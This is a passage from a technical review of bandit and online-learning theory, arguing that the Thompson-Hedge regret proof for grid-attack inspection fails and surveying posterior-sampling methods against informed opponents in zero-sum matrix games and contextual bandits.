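Xu and colleagues also compare Thompson-Hedge with Rexp3 in simulated grids of 10 and 20 nodes, using two gamma priors for the attack rates, and find that Thompson-Hedge has lower regret. This is some evidence that the algorithm can work well when the costs are visible, but the experiments have several weaknesses as a test of the theorem.

The theorem concerns the worst cost sequence for each set of rates. The simulations draw cost sequences at random and take the highest regret among them, which can be far below the true worst case. Follow-the-leader would pass this test. If fair coin flips decide which of two actions earns 1, its regret over 10,000 rounds will rarely exceed 300, even in the worst of a thousand random sequences, but its regret is 5,000 on the alternating sequence designed to defeat it. A proper test would search for bad sequences, for example by raising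 the cost at nodes that the algorithm has become unlikely to inspect.

Each cost sequence also gets only one run, so the recorded regret includes luck in the attack counts and in the learner's choices. Taking the highest regret from many single runs tends to select unlucky ones, which raises the estimate, but the limited choice of sequences lowers it, so the net effect is unclear. By comparison, Besbes and colleagues averaged 20,000 runs per sequence when they tested Rexp3. With a fixed variation budget, they found that its regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

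The plotted curve also cannot be the bound in the theorem. Xu and colleagues report that the plotted curve falls below Rexp3's regret in places, and that regret cannot exceed T, but the theorem's formula gives more than 3T at the variation used in the simulations.

Rexp3 is a weak baseline for this problem because it ignores the revealed costs. It can detect a rise in the cost of an attack at a node only by inspecting that node, and each restart discards everything it has learned, including what it has learned about attack rates that never change. Thompson-Hedge receives the new cost the same day and keeps its estimates of the rates. Its lower regret may be due entirely to this extra information. A better baseline would draw rates from the same posterior, multiply the implied average counts by the previous day's costs and inspect the node with the highest result. It would use the same information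 without Hedge, so the comparison would show whether Hedge reduces regret.

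## Does the proof of the Thompson-Hedge bound hold?

The proof does not hold. Xu and colleagues first bound the regret of a defender who knows the attack rates. They then argue that a defender who samples the rates from the posterior does equally well on average, but this step misapplies a true fact about posterior sampling. The theorem is also false for some gamma priors when there are as many nodes as rounds and both are large.

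### The steps of the proof

Write B for the bound when the rates are known, (8 + 2√2) · (m V_T ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The argument has five steps:

1. For all attack rates λ and all cost sequences c within the variation budget, Hedge with the true rates has dynamic regret of at most B.
2. The regret of Thompson-Hedge is the regret of Hedge with the true rates plus a gap. The gap is the reward of Hedge with the true rates minus the reward of Thompson-Hedge.
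3. Given the history, the sampled rates have the same distribution as the true rates.
4. The gap is therefore zero on average.
5. The Bayesian sup regret of Thompson-Hedge is therefore at most B.

Step 1 is sound for the algorithm once its two printed errors are corrected. Step 2 is arithmetic, and step 3 is true under certain conditions. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, and step 5 would not follow even if step 4 were true.

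### What the identity says

Step 3 is the posterior-sampling identity. Let H be the history before a round and λ′ the rates that the learner draws in that round. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, state the identity as

E[g(λ′) | H] = E[g(λ) | H]

for every function g that the history determines. Such a function may use past observations, but its only other input is one set of rates. The learner must also draw λ′ from the correct posterior.

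Suppose the posterior gives one environment a probability of 2/3 and another 1/3. Given the history, the sampled environment and the true one are independent and both follow this distribution, so they differ with probability 4/9.

### The reward depends on the true rates

Let A(λ) be the action an algorithm chooses when it receives the rates λ, and let f(a; λ) be the mean reward of action a when the true rates are λ. In a one-round example, one of two actions, chosen with equal probability, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The algorithm chooses the action that gives 1 according to the rates it receives.

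| Quantity | Formula | Average in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of a learner who knows the truth | f(A(λ); λ) | 1 |
| Reward the sampling learner would earn if its sample were true | f(A(λ′); λ′) | 1 |
| Reward the sampling learner really earns | f(A(λ′); λ) | 1/2 |

The identity implies that the first two quantities are equal on average. Step 4 requires the first and third to be equal, but here they differ by 1/2. The third quantity depends on both the sampled rates and the true rates, so it is not a function of one set of rates.

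The same error affects Thompson-Hedge from the second round on. With the same two actions, a learning rate of 1 and no restarts, Thompson-Hedge and Hedge with the true rates both start with equal weights, so they do equally well in round one. In round two, Hedge with the true rates plays the better action with probability 0.73. Thompson-Hedge has updated its weights with a draw from the prior, which is wrong half the time, so its average probability is 0.50. After one observation its draws are always correct, but the first draw stays in its weights. Over a long game the gap adds up to about 0.62, which is nonzero but small because a single observation reveals the true rates.

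Osband and colleagues use the identity correctly. They study a learner that draws an environment at the start of each episode and follows the best plan for it. The identity lets them replace the value of the unknown best plan with the chosen plan's value in the sampled environment. They still subtract the chosen plan's value in the true environment. In the one-round example, this leaves 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is the regret. The rest of their proof shows that the difference shrinks as the learner collects data, and their final bound includes the total regret from learning.

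### The weights combine many samples

The identity applies to one draw at a time. Hedge with the true rates uses the same λ in every round of a batch, while the weights of Thompson-Hedge combine a separate draw from each round. Even if each draw has the same distribution as λ, the draws together do not have the same joint distribution as λ repeated in every round.

For example, suppose action A is better than action B with probability 0.9, and the first three observations are too noisy to change this belief noticeably. Each update multiplies the weight of the action that looks better by e, relative to the other. After three rounds, Hedge with the true rates plays A with an average probability of 0.862, while Thompson-Hedge, which makes three separate draws, plays it with an average probability of 0.879. The two algorithms therefore choose differently on average, even before accounting for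 the reward.

They also inspect different nodes and so see different attack counts, but the identity compares two sets of rates given the same history. This problem is easier to repair, because Hedge with known rates ignores the attack counts. Its probabilities depend only on the rates and costs, so a proof can condition on the history of Thompson-Hedge throughout. This repair fails for the printed weight rule, because those weights also depend on which nodes the defender inspected.

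A published proof in reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the environment, contained a related mistake. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári analysed an algorithm that keeps one sample for several rounds and uses the data to decide when to draw again. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives a counterexample to their argument. It has one action, which is equally likely to pay 1 every round or 0 every round, and the learner draws again once it has received a reward of 1, or after 1,000 rounds.

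If the action's true payoff is 1 and its sampled payoff is 0, the learner corrects the error after one round. If the true payoff is 0 and the sampled payoff is 1, the error lasts for all 1,000 rounds. Each case has probability 1/4, so the total sampled payoff exceeds the true total by about 250 on average. The proof treated this difference as zero. Osband and Van Roy recommend calling the theorem a conjecture, since it may be true even though its proof is wrong.

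### A zero average is not enough against an informed adversary

If the gap averaged zero over the prior for every fixed cost sequence, that would help against an uninformed adversary. But for Bayesian sup regret, the proof would still need to bound E_λ sup_c of the gap.

Another small example separates the two. An attack hits one of two nodes with equal probability. It costs the same at either node, and the adversary sets this cost to 0 or 1. One defender always inspects node 1 and another always inspects node 2. For either cost, both defenders earn the same on average. But an adversary who knows which node is under attack can set the cost to 1 for node 1 and 0 for node 2. The first defender then earns 1/2 on average and the second earns nothing.

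An informed adversary also undermines step 3, because its costs can carry information about the rates. Suppose two nodes have the same gamma prior and the adversary always makes attacks costlier at the node with the lower rate. The first day's costs then identify the node with the higher rate. The gamma update uses only the attack counts, so until those counts become informative, about half the draws rank the nodes wrongly. Given everything the defender has seen, the sampled rates no longer have the same distribution as the true ones. To use this information, the defender would need a model of how the adversary sets the costs.

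The identity holds for some adversaries. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) includes one that chooses its move from past observations and reveals it before the learner responds. The move gives the learner no information about the unknown parameter beyond what the history already contains.

### Is the bound true anyway?

The bound could hold even if its proof is wrong, so it needs a separate test. Regret against constant costs is a lower bound on Bayesian sup regret, because constant costs satisfy every variation budget. They also carry no information about the attack rates. If every attack costs the same, the defender faces an ordinary N-armed bandit with fixed payoff distributions.

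For that problem, Bubeck and Liu cite a lower bound showing that some prior forces regret of order √(NT) on every learner. Foster and Rakhlin prove the corresponding worst-case result by raising the mean payoff of the action that the learner plays least. The learner plays this action too rarely to detect the change. If mV_T is fixed at 1, B grows as (ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so the lower bound exceeds B once N grows faster than T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

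So the bound cannot hold for every prior. This does not yet refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes independent gamma priors. The standard hard priors make one randomly chosen action slightly better than all the others, so the actions' payoffs are not independent.

Independent gamma priors can be hard enough too. Suppose m = 1, so that the defender records only whether a node was attacked, and every attack causes a loss of 1. There are as many nodes as rounds, and each rate has the prior Gamma(1/N, 1), which makes nearly all rates close to zero and a few substantial. Xu and colleagues describe their bound as uniform over the gamma parameters, so it should cover this case.

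Write θ = 1 − e^(−λ) for a node's daily probability of an attack. For large N, any defender's regret satisfies a simple lower bound:

1. The largest rate is below x with probability close to exp(−E₁(x)), where E₁(x) is the integral of e^(−y)/y from x to infinity. Averaging θ over this distribution gives about 0.376 for the best node, so the benchmark earns about 0.376T.
2. Call a node "found" once the defender has seen an attack there. An inspection of any other node earns at most about ln 2 / N on average, because days without an attack only lower the defender's estimate of its rate.
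3. Let S be the sum of θ over all found nodes. An inspection finds a new node with probability θ and then adds θ to S. It therefore raises S by at most the prior average of θ², which is about ln(4/3)/N, or 0.288/N.
4. After t rounds, S is at most about 0.288t/N on average. The expected reward in the next round is at most this amount plus ln 2 / N.
5. Adding up T = N rounds gives a total reward of at most about 0.144T + 0.7. The regret is therefore at least about 0.23T.

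The next table compares this with the theorem for two variation budgets. The smaller budget, V_T = √(ln N / T), is the lowest for which the batch length in the known-rate derivation is at most T.

| Nodes and rounds | Regret of any defender, at least | Claimed bound, V_T = 1 | Claimed bound, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,300 | 10,500 | 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 23,000 | 52,700 | 11,600 |
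| 1,000,000 | 230,000 | 260,000 | 40,200 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,300,000 | 1,270,000 | 137,000 |

With V_T = 1, the claimed bound is too low for any learner to achieve once there are about 1.5 million nodes and rounds. With the smaller budget, this happens at about 22,000. Changing the algorithm would not help in these cases.

No electricity grid's defender has only one day per node. The calculation also does not show that the bound is violated when N grows faster than T^(1/3) but much more slowly than T. For the 11-node grid data, the theorem's inequality holds, but only because the claimed bound exceeds T.

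### Publication and the case for the algorithm

Xu and colleagues posted the preprint containing this proof in February 2021 and published the paper in *Automatica* the same year. The proof in the journal version may differ, but no proof could establish the same theorem, because the gamma example contradicts its statement. A university record for the journal article shows 28 citations, and neither that record nor the article's entry in the dblp bibliography lists a correction or reply.

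Thompson-Hedge may still work well even though the proof fails. The attack rates never change, so the defender's estimates improve at every node it keeps inspecting. With few nodes and many rounds, learning the rates may add little regret compared with tracking the changing costs. This is consistent with the simulations, where Thompson-Hedge had lower regret than Rexp3.

### What a correct bound would have to add

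The bound for known rates holds, again for the corrected algorithm. When the rates are unknown, the bound must include a second term for the added regret from learning them.

Against an uninformed adversary, a modified algorithm has such a bound. In each round, the defender draws one set of rates from the exact posterior and uses it to recompute all the Hedge weights since the last restart. The weights then depend on one draw instead of many. For any fixed cost sequence, the proof runs as follows:

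1. The history determines the past costs. Given the history, the node that the defender inspects therefore has the same distribution as the node that Hedge would inspect with the true rates.
2. Give each node a score, equal to an optimistic estimate of its average attack count times its cost in the current round. The costs are fixed, so the score does not depend on the true rates once the history is known. The two nodes therefore have the same average score.
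3. The gap therefore splits into two parts, as regret does in Bubeck and Liu's proof, with Hedge's node in place of the best action. The same argument limits both parts.

Russo and Van Roy use the same split to analyse ordinary Thompson sampling. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and more rounds than actions, they obtain a Bayesian regret bound of

2N + 4√(NT(2 + 6 ln T))

The modified algorithm's learning term is also of order √(NT ln T), so its regret against an uninformed adversary is at most B plus a term of this order. For a fixed number of nodes and a fixed positive variation budget, B grows faster than the learning term, so the bound still grows as T^(2/3). However, the constants are poor. With 11 nodes and 10,000 rounds, Russo and Van Roy's formula gives about 10,060, which is more than T.

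An informed adversary requires a different argument, because its costs can depend on λ. A belief based only on attack counts is then not the correct posterior, so step 1 of the repaired proof fails. One alternative is to use confidence intervals for the attack rates that are valid for every λ, even when the costs contain information about λ. The proof would then have to bound the cost of learning for each λ and every cost sequence before averaging over the prior.

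## What happens when the opponent knows the payoffs and the learner does not?

An opponent that knows the payoffs can pick moves that give the learner low payoffs and also avoid every move that would show the learner what it needs to know. Repeated matrix games are a simple setting for studying this. In each round, the learner picks one of N actions and the opponent simultaneously picks one of m. A fixed matrix gives the learner's average payoff for each of the mN pairs, and the opponent loses whatever the learner gains. The learner does not know the matrix. After each round, it sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff for the pair played, but not what its other actions would have earned.

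A learner that knew the payoff matrix could calculate an equilibrium strategy, a list of probabilities that earns at least the equilibrium value on average against any opponent. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure regret against this value. In their version of Thompson sampling, the learner draws a matrix from its posterior each round, calculates the equilibrium strategy for that matrix, and uses that strategy to draw an action.

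### A payoff the learner never sees

Their counterexample has two actions on each side. The learner knows every payoff except r, which is 1 or −1 with equal prior probability.

| | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays 1 | r | 0 |
| Opponent plays 2 | 0 | −1 |

If r = 1, the learner's action 1 is better whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best reply is action 2, and the equilibrium value is 0. If r = −1, the learner loses 1 whenever the two actions match. Each player should then choose each action with probability 1/2, and the value is −1/2.

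Suppose r = 1 and the opponent, who knows this, always plays action 2. Half the time the learner draws r = 1 and plays action 1. The other half it draws r = −1 and tosses a coin to choose its action. It therefore plays action 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 1 each time it does. Because the opponent never plays action 1, no payoff depends on r and the learner's posterior never changes. The learner's regret over T rounds is T/4, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

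Here the learner incurs regret without gaining any information. The usual analysis of Thompson sampling rules this out for a single player, because a round with high regret also brings information about the best action.

How much the opponent knows affects the average over the prior. An informed opponent tosses a coin when r = −1, and every learner then earns exactly the equilibrium value, so the average regret is T/8. An opponent who always plays action 2 without knowing r causes the same regret of T/4 when r = 1. When r = −1, however, the learner earns −1/4 per round against a value of −1/2, so its regret is −T/4 and the average is zero. (Against the best fixed action, the regret is T/4 in both cases, because action 1 would have earned 0 in every round.)

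The informed opponent's behaviour is evidence about r. If r were −1, an opponent playing its equilibrium strategy would choose action 1 half the time, so ten rounds without action 1 would favour r = 1 by 1,024 to 1. The learner misses this evidence because it updates only on payoffs, just as the grid defender misses what an informed adversary's costs reveal.

### Upper confidence bounds

The first remedy of O'Donoghue and colleagues replaces the random draw with a deliberate overestimate. For each pair of actions, the learner takes the average payoff so far and adds a bonus of

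√(2 ln(2mNT²) / n)

where n is the number of times the players have chosen that pair, or 1 if they never have. It then plays the equilibrium strategy for the inflated matrix.

In the counterexample, this learner treats the unseen r as at least 1 and plays action 1, which is the correct choice if r = 1. If r = −1, the opponent can exploit this choice only by also playing action 1, which reveals r.

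The general proof follows the same idea. With high probability, every inflated entry is at least as large as the true one, so the equilibrium value of the inflated matrix is at least the true value. If the learner earns less than the true value in some round, the entries in play must therefore have been overestimates. The learner observes one of those entries, which makes its bonus smaller. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the stated bound is

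regret ≤ 1 + 2√(mNT · ln(2mNT²))

This bound holds for every matrix and every opponent, including one that knows the matrix and the learner's current probabilities, so it is a worst-case bound with the equilibrium value as the benchmark.

The constant 2 is too small for the proof given. The proof counts the bonus once, but an inflated entry can exceed the true payoff by twice the bonus. The sum over rounds also omits a factor of √2. Correcting both errors gives a constant of 4√2 and leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

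For N = 10, m = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the stated bound is about 6,800 and the corrected one is above the trivial bound of 10,000. The Exp3 bound, which also applies to the equilibrium benchmark, is 679. It does not depend on m, because Exp3 does not use the opponent's actions. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer upper confidence bounds to Exp3 in a game of this size, and the evidence in their favor comes from experiments.

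### K-learning

The second remedy, K-learning, keeps the prior. For each of its actions a, the learner calculates

K_a(z) = ln E exp(Σ_b z_b · A(b, a))

where A(b, a) is the payoff when the opponent plays b, and the expectation is over the posterior. The exponential gives extra weight to high payoffs, so uncertainty makes an action look better. The learner then finds the opponent strategy y and the temperature τ that minimise

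τ · ln Σ_a exp K_a(y/τ)

and plays each action with probability proportional to exp K_a(y/τ) at that minimum. In the counterexample, this expression is always positive. It approaches zero only as y puts all its weight on the opponent's action 2 and τ goes to zero, and in that limit the learner always plays action 1. Its regret is then zero when r = 1, although it never learns r.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that K-learning's Bayesian regret is at most

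2√(mNT · ln N · (1 + ln T))

They conclude that both remedies work against informed opponents. However, the proof for K-learning does not cover an opponent that knows the matrix from the start, and a small change to the counterexample shows that the bound can fail against such an opponent.

Suppose the prior probability of r = 1 is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The minimum is now at τ ≈ 0.28, where y gives probability 0.27 to the opponent's action 1. The learner plays action 2 with probability 0.108. If r is 1, the opponent's best response is still to play action 2 every time. The learner sees nothing new, so it keeps the same probabilities and loses 0.108 every round. Averaged over the prior, its regret is at least about 0.01T, which eventually exceeds any bound of order √T.

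K-learning is optimistic on average over its posterior, so it is not very optimistic about r = 1 if it considers that value unlikely. The bonus in the first remedy depends only on how often the learner has seen an entry, so a misleading prior cannot remove it.

### The cost of guarding against every opponent

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested these algorithms in a "robust bandit" problem, in which the payoff of each action depends on an outcome the learner does not choose. Each random game had 10 actions and 5 outcomes, and lasted 1,000 rounds. In one version, nature drew the outcomes from probabilities that changed at random every 50 rounds. In the other, an opponent knew the payoff matrix and the learner's probabilities of choosing each action, and chose the outcome worst for the learner on average. The two naive methods ignore the outcomes and treat the problem as an ordinary bandit.

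| Algorithm | Mean reward, nature | Negative rewards, nature | Mean reward, best response | Negative rewards, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |
| Upper confidence bounds | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 1.159 | 15.9% | −1.703 | 100% |
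| Naive upper confidence bounds | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

Against the best-responding opponent, K-learning earned the most and Thompson sampling earned almost nothing. Against nature, the naive methods and Exp3 had the highest average rewards, because an equilibrium strategy guards against outcomes that nature does not deliberately choose. K-learning earned about a quarter less than the naive method but had far fewer losses.

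Exp3 aims to do nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, Exp3 moves towards always playing rock, which earns 0.4 per round on average. The equilibrium strategy averages zero against this opponent. But if the opponent switches to always playing paper, a learner that always plays rock loses every round until it adapts.

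K-learning performed well against an informed opponent in random games. This does not conflict with the example above, which uses a specially chosen matrix and prior.

### Feeding posterior draws to Hedge

To compete with the best fixed action instead of the equilibrium value, Li and colleagues combine a posterior over payoffs with an algorithm designed for full information. Each round has five steps:

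1. Draw an action from the current probabilities.
2. Observe the opponent's action and the noisy payoff.
3. Update the posterior over the payoff matrix.
4. Use the posterior to construct an "imagined reward" for every action against the move the opponent just made.
5. Update the probabilities as if the imagined rewards were real.

The last step uses either Hedge or regret matching. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the learner did. It plays actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals and never plays the others. Under full information, its worst-case regret is of order √(NT), which is worse than Hedge's √(T ln N), but it has no learning rate to tune.

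The simplest imagined reward is a single draw from the posterior, much as in Thompson-Hedge. Li and colleagues prove that this can fail with regret matching. In their example, the learner earns 1 if the two players' actions match and 1 − Δ otherwise, and the opponent always plays its best response. If the learner is playing action 2 with certainty, the opponent plays action 1, and the learner earns 1 − Δ per round when action 1 would have earned 1.

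The learner soon learns what action 2 earns against the opponent's action 1. It never sees what its action 1 would earn, so it keeps drawing that payoff from the prior, which has mean 0 and variance 1. On average, action 1 therefore looks worse than action 2 by about 1 − Δ each round, and the running total of these differences drifts downward. While the total is negative, regret matching never plays action 1. With positive probability, the learner plays action 2 for the whole game and has regret ΔT.

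With Δ = 0.1 and an assumed noise variance of 0.1, the paper's calculation gives a probability of at least 0.54 that the learner remains stuck. This probability must be conditional on the learner already being in that position. The symmetric case, in which the learner is stuck on action 1, is equally likely at the start, so neither case can have an overall probability above 1/2.

The example also uses a prior centred far below the true payoffs. Li and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that regret stays linear when the prior is correct.

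### Plain draws with Hedge

The appendix on this failure covers only regret matching, not Hedge. The matching game is a poor test for Hedge because a learner using a well-tuned Hedge keeps its probabilities close to one half for many rounds and so sees all four payoffs. But plain draws can fail with Hedge in another game, where the learner again knows all payoffs but one.

| | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 |
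|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent plays 2 | 1 with prior probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |

The game lasts 10,000 rounds. The opponent plays its action 1 for the first 1,000 rounds and its action 2 for the rest. By round 1,000, the learner, using Hedge with its tuned learning rate of 0.0235, plays its own action 1 with a probability of about 1 in 17 billion. From then on, the draws for the unknown payoff of the learner's action 1 average 1/4, while its action 2 earns 1/2, so action 1 falls further behind and the learner almost certainly never tries it again.

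If the unknown payoff is 1, action 1 would have earned 9,000 in total, while the learner earns about 5,470. Its regret is then about 3,500, and its average regret over the prior is about 900. If the opponent always switches after a tenth of the game, this regret grows in proportion to T, even though the prior is correct. The opponent does not need to know the payoff, because it plays the same sequence whatever the payoff is.

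As in Thompson-Hedge, the separate draws largely average out, so the learner acts almost as if the unknown payoff were 1/4 and has no reason to explore. The modified hybrid in the previous section avoids this by recomputing all the weights from one draw. When that draw sets the unknown payoff to 1, action 1 gets credit for every earlier round in which the opponent played action 2, and after enough such rounds the learner tries it.

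### Taking the highest of several draws

Li and colleagues fix the failure by making the imagined rewards optimistic. For each action, the learner takes M independent draws from the posterior, keeps the highest, and clips it to [0, 1].

With M = 10 in the game above, the highest draw for the unknown payoff is 1 about 94% of the time. Action 1 so gains an average of 0.44 per round on action 2 and makes up its deficit of 1,000 in about 2,250 rounds. The learner then tries action 1, and a single observation shows whether the unknown payoff is 1.

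The proof splits the regret in each round into three parts. Write f(a) for the true average payoff of action a against the opponent's move, R(a) for its imagined reward, and A for the action the learner plays. For any comparison action a,

f(a) − f(A) = [R(a) − R(A)] + [f(a) − R(a)] + [R(A) − f(A)]

- The first part is the regret measured in imagined rewards. The usual Hedge bound limits its total, because the imagined rewards lie between 0 and 1.
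- The second part is positive only when the imagined reward of the comparison action is too low. With enough draws, the probability of this is at most of order 1/√T in each round, so the total is at most of order √T.
- The third part is the amount by which the learner overestimates the action it plays. It sees the payoff of that action, so a large overestimate brings information and cannot persist.

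With plain draws, the second part causes the failure. Hedge performs well on the imagined rewards, but those rewards are too low. In the game above, when the unknown payoff is 1, the three parts average −1/4, 3/4 and 0 per round after the opponent switches, which adds up to a regret of 1/2 per round.

### Information gain

The bound on the third part depends on the information gain, written I, which measures how much the whole history tells the learner about the payoffs. If the learner's uncertainty about an entry has variance s² and the noise has variance σ², one observation of that entry adds

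½ · ln(1 + s²/σ²)

The first observations of an entry add the most, because s² falls as the learner sees the entry more often. The resulting bound, up to constant factors, is

regret ≤ (Hedge's full-information regret) + √(β · I · T)

where β is of order ln(NT). For a matrix with unrelated entries, I can be as large as (mN/2) · ln(1 + T/(mNσ²)) when each entry has a prior variance of 1. With 10 actions against 5, a noise variance of 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 133. If payoffs are instead linear in 5 known features of each pair of actions, it is at most about 19, however many actions there are.

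The main theoretical benefit of the method is that, if payoffs have a simple structure, regret depends on the number of actions only through logarithms, while the Exp3 bound grows as √(N ln N). However, the constants in the proof are large. With them, the second term is about 18,000 for the unrelated matrix and 7,000 for the linear one, so it is below the trivial bound of 10,000 only in the linear case.

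The proof also needs the highest draw to exceed an upper confidence bound with high probability, which takes a very large number of draws. For 10 actions, its formula for M gives about 46,000 draws per action at round 10,000. A learner could add the bonus directly with much less computation, and Li and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for that version. In their sensitivity test, they found little difference between 10, 20 and 30 draws, but the theorem does not cover so few.

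### Which opponents does the bound cover?

Li and colleagues state the theorem for a fixed payoff matrix and the worst sequence of opponent actions, which would make it a worst-case guarantee. But the proof only bounds regret averaged over the prior, which is a weaker result, and one of its lemmas assumes that the opponent's action is independent of the payoffs given the shared history.

The opponent can therefore react to everything both players have seen, but it cannot know anything else about the matrix. Of the four criteria, the proof bounds uninformed-adversary regret, extended to opponents that adapt during the game. It does not bound Bayesian sup regret or cover the best-responding opponent in the paper's experiments.

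Confidence intervals that hold for each fixed matrix would remove the assumption. Li and colleagues note that Sessa and colleagues analysed Hedge with upper confidence bounds this way in 2019, though their regret bound is larger by about the square root of the maximum information gain. A learner can therefore earn the best fixed action's reward against an informed opponent. For a plain payoff matrix, the same change would probably work for the highest of several draws, since the proof already relies on these draws exceeding a confidence bound.

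### How well optimistic draws work

The experiments compare optimistic draws with upper confidence bounds and with Exp3's importance-weighted estimates, each paired in turn with Hedge and regret matching. In random zero-sum games with up to 100 actions per player and 10 million rounds, optimistic draws generally reduced average regret fastest. They did so in self-play, against a fixed opponent, and against a best-responding opponent that knew the payoff matrix.

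Li and colleagues also ran a version of the robust bandit problem with changing nature:

| Imagined rewards | Update | Mean reward | Negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | Hedge (Exp3) | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| Importance-weighted | Regret matching | 1.50 | 12.6% |
| Highest of several draws | Hedge | 1.55 | 2.5% |
| Highest of several draws | Regret matching | 1.55 | 8.8% |

In this experiment, optimistic draws with Hedge combined a high average with few losses, which no algorithm in the earlier experiment did. The two experiments used different random matrices, so their figures are not directly comparable.

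Two applications had more structure. In the first, a radar chose among 27 patterns of carrier frequencies while a jammer used the radar's last 10 actions to try to match them. To reach an average regret of 0.01, optimistic draws with Hedge needed 3.7% as many rounds as Exp3 and 31% as many as upper confidence bounds with Hedge. In the second, 528 players chose routes through a model of the Sioux Falls road network. Optimistic draws with regret matching needed 8% as many rounds as Exp3 to reach the target regret.

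The choice of update also made a large difference. In the traffic problem, regret matching needed about a fifth as many rounds as Hedge when both used optimistic draws, although its theoretical bound is worse. Regret matching with upper confidence bounds did almost as well, so much of the improvement there came from the update and not from sampling.

The advantage over Exp3 shrinks in large games without structure. When both players had the same number of actions and the number of rounds was fixed, average regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions with optimistic draws, but only as its square root with Exp3. This agrees with the theory, because a learner that estimates every entry of the matrix has many more quantities to learn. The main experiments do not include plain draws with Hedge, so they do not show how often that combination would fail in practice.

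### Self-play

The failures above require an opponent whose moves hide a payoff from the learner. In self-play, both sides use the same algorithm and have the same information. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did well against itself in rock-paper-scissors, even though a best-responding opponent exploited it badly. They left open whether Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in self-play.

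*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) proves such a result for centralised self-play, where one learner controls both players. The learner first plays every pair of actions once. In each later round, it draws one matrix from the posterior, calculates an equilibrium of that matrix, and uses it to set both players' strategies.

The duality gap measures performance by adding up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response against the other's current strategy. It is zero exactly when the two strategies form an equilibrium. Unlike regret against the equilibrium value, the gap cannot be negative, so one player's mistakes cannot cancel the other's.

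For every fixed game with a unique equilibrium, the expected total gap is at most of order √T. If the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player uses a single action, it is at most of order ln T. The proof deals with three kinds of rounds:

1. In some rounds, the drawn matrix is far from the true one on the actions that the equilibrium uses. At any time there is at least a fixed chance of a draw close enough to the truth that both players use all the equilibrium actions, so the learner keeps collecting data on them. The expected number of these bad rounds stays bounded.
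2. In most rounds, the learner uses the right actions but gets their probabilities slightly wrong. The errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of observations, and they add up to order √T.
3. In the remaining rounds, an action outside the equilibrium looks profitable. The learner needs only about ln T observations to rule it out.

With a pure equilibrium, the second kind of error disappears, because a learner that uses the right action plays it with probability 1.

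Abe and colleagues also calculate the exact coefficient of √T. If each player's equilibrium strategy gives equal probability to d actions and the noise has standard deviation σ, the coefficient is 4σ√(2d) times the expected maximum of d standard normal variables. For σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the total gap is about 451 with two actions and 829 with three. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the order √T for all games with mixed equilibria.

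The constants in these upper bounds depend on the game. They can be very large when a small change in the payoffs would change which actions the equilibrium uses, so the theorem does not give a single bound for all matrices. It also excludes games with several equilibria. In simulations of six kinds of game, including one with several equilibria and random games with 50 actions per player, Thompson sampling had a smaller total gap than the two other methods tested, one of which had both players use the upper confidence bound algorithm.

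Controlling both players makes learning much easier, whatever the algorithm. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) also assumes central control and studies games with a pure equilibrium. Its algorithm tries pairs of actions and eliminates those that the data show are not close to an equilibrium. The regret is of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ measures how far the other pairs are from equilibrium. This is logarithmic in T, like the bound for Thompson sampling, but the algorithm uses no posterior. The paper also cites an earlier result of the same order in T for two players who run Tsallis-INF independently, so logarithmic regret does not require central control.

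The first counterexample in this section shows why self-play helps. Suppose again that r = 1, but now both players act on one shared draw from the posterior. Half the time the draw is r = −1, and each player tosses a coin to choose an action. Both then play action 1 with probability 1/4, so they see the payoff r with probability 1/8 in each round. If payoffs have no noise, they learn r after eight rounds on average.

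Separate draws also let the learner discover r. The opponent then plays action 1 with probability 1/4 and the learner with probability 3/4, so the learner sees r with probability 3/16 in each round. Because the opponent does not know r either, it no longer avoids the action that reveals r.

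## What can be guaranteed when only part of the environment is adversarial?

In a matrix game, the payoffs are fixed and only the opponent's moves are adversarial. Many other problems divide similarly. For example, visitors may reach a website in any order, while each kind of visitor keeps responding to an advertisement in the same way. The learner can then put a prior on the fixed part, the parameter λ, and assume nothing about the rest. Its guarantees depend on what the adversary knows about λ and how much of the adversary's choice the learner sees.

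### Contexts in any order

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context x before each choice, such as a description of the next patient. Action a has mean payoff f(λ, x, a). The learner knows the function f but not λ, and sees only the payoff of the action it plays. The benchmark is the best action for each round's context, so it is dynamic, but it needs no variation budget because the learner can see what has changed from the context. Thompson sampling plays the action that would be best for the current context if its draw of λ were correct.

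Neu, Papini and colleagues analyse this method for payoffs of 0 or 1 in *Lifting the Information Ratio* (2022). In their model, λ comes from a prior that the learner knows, and an adversary chooses the contexts. The adversary may randomise and may use all earlier contexts, actions and payoffs, but not λ or the learner's draw for the current round.

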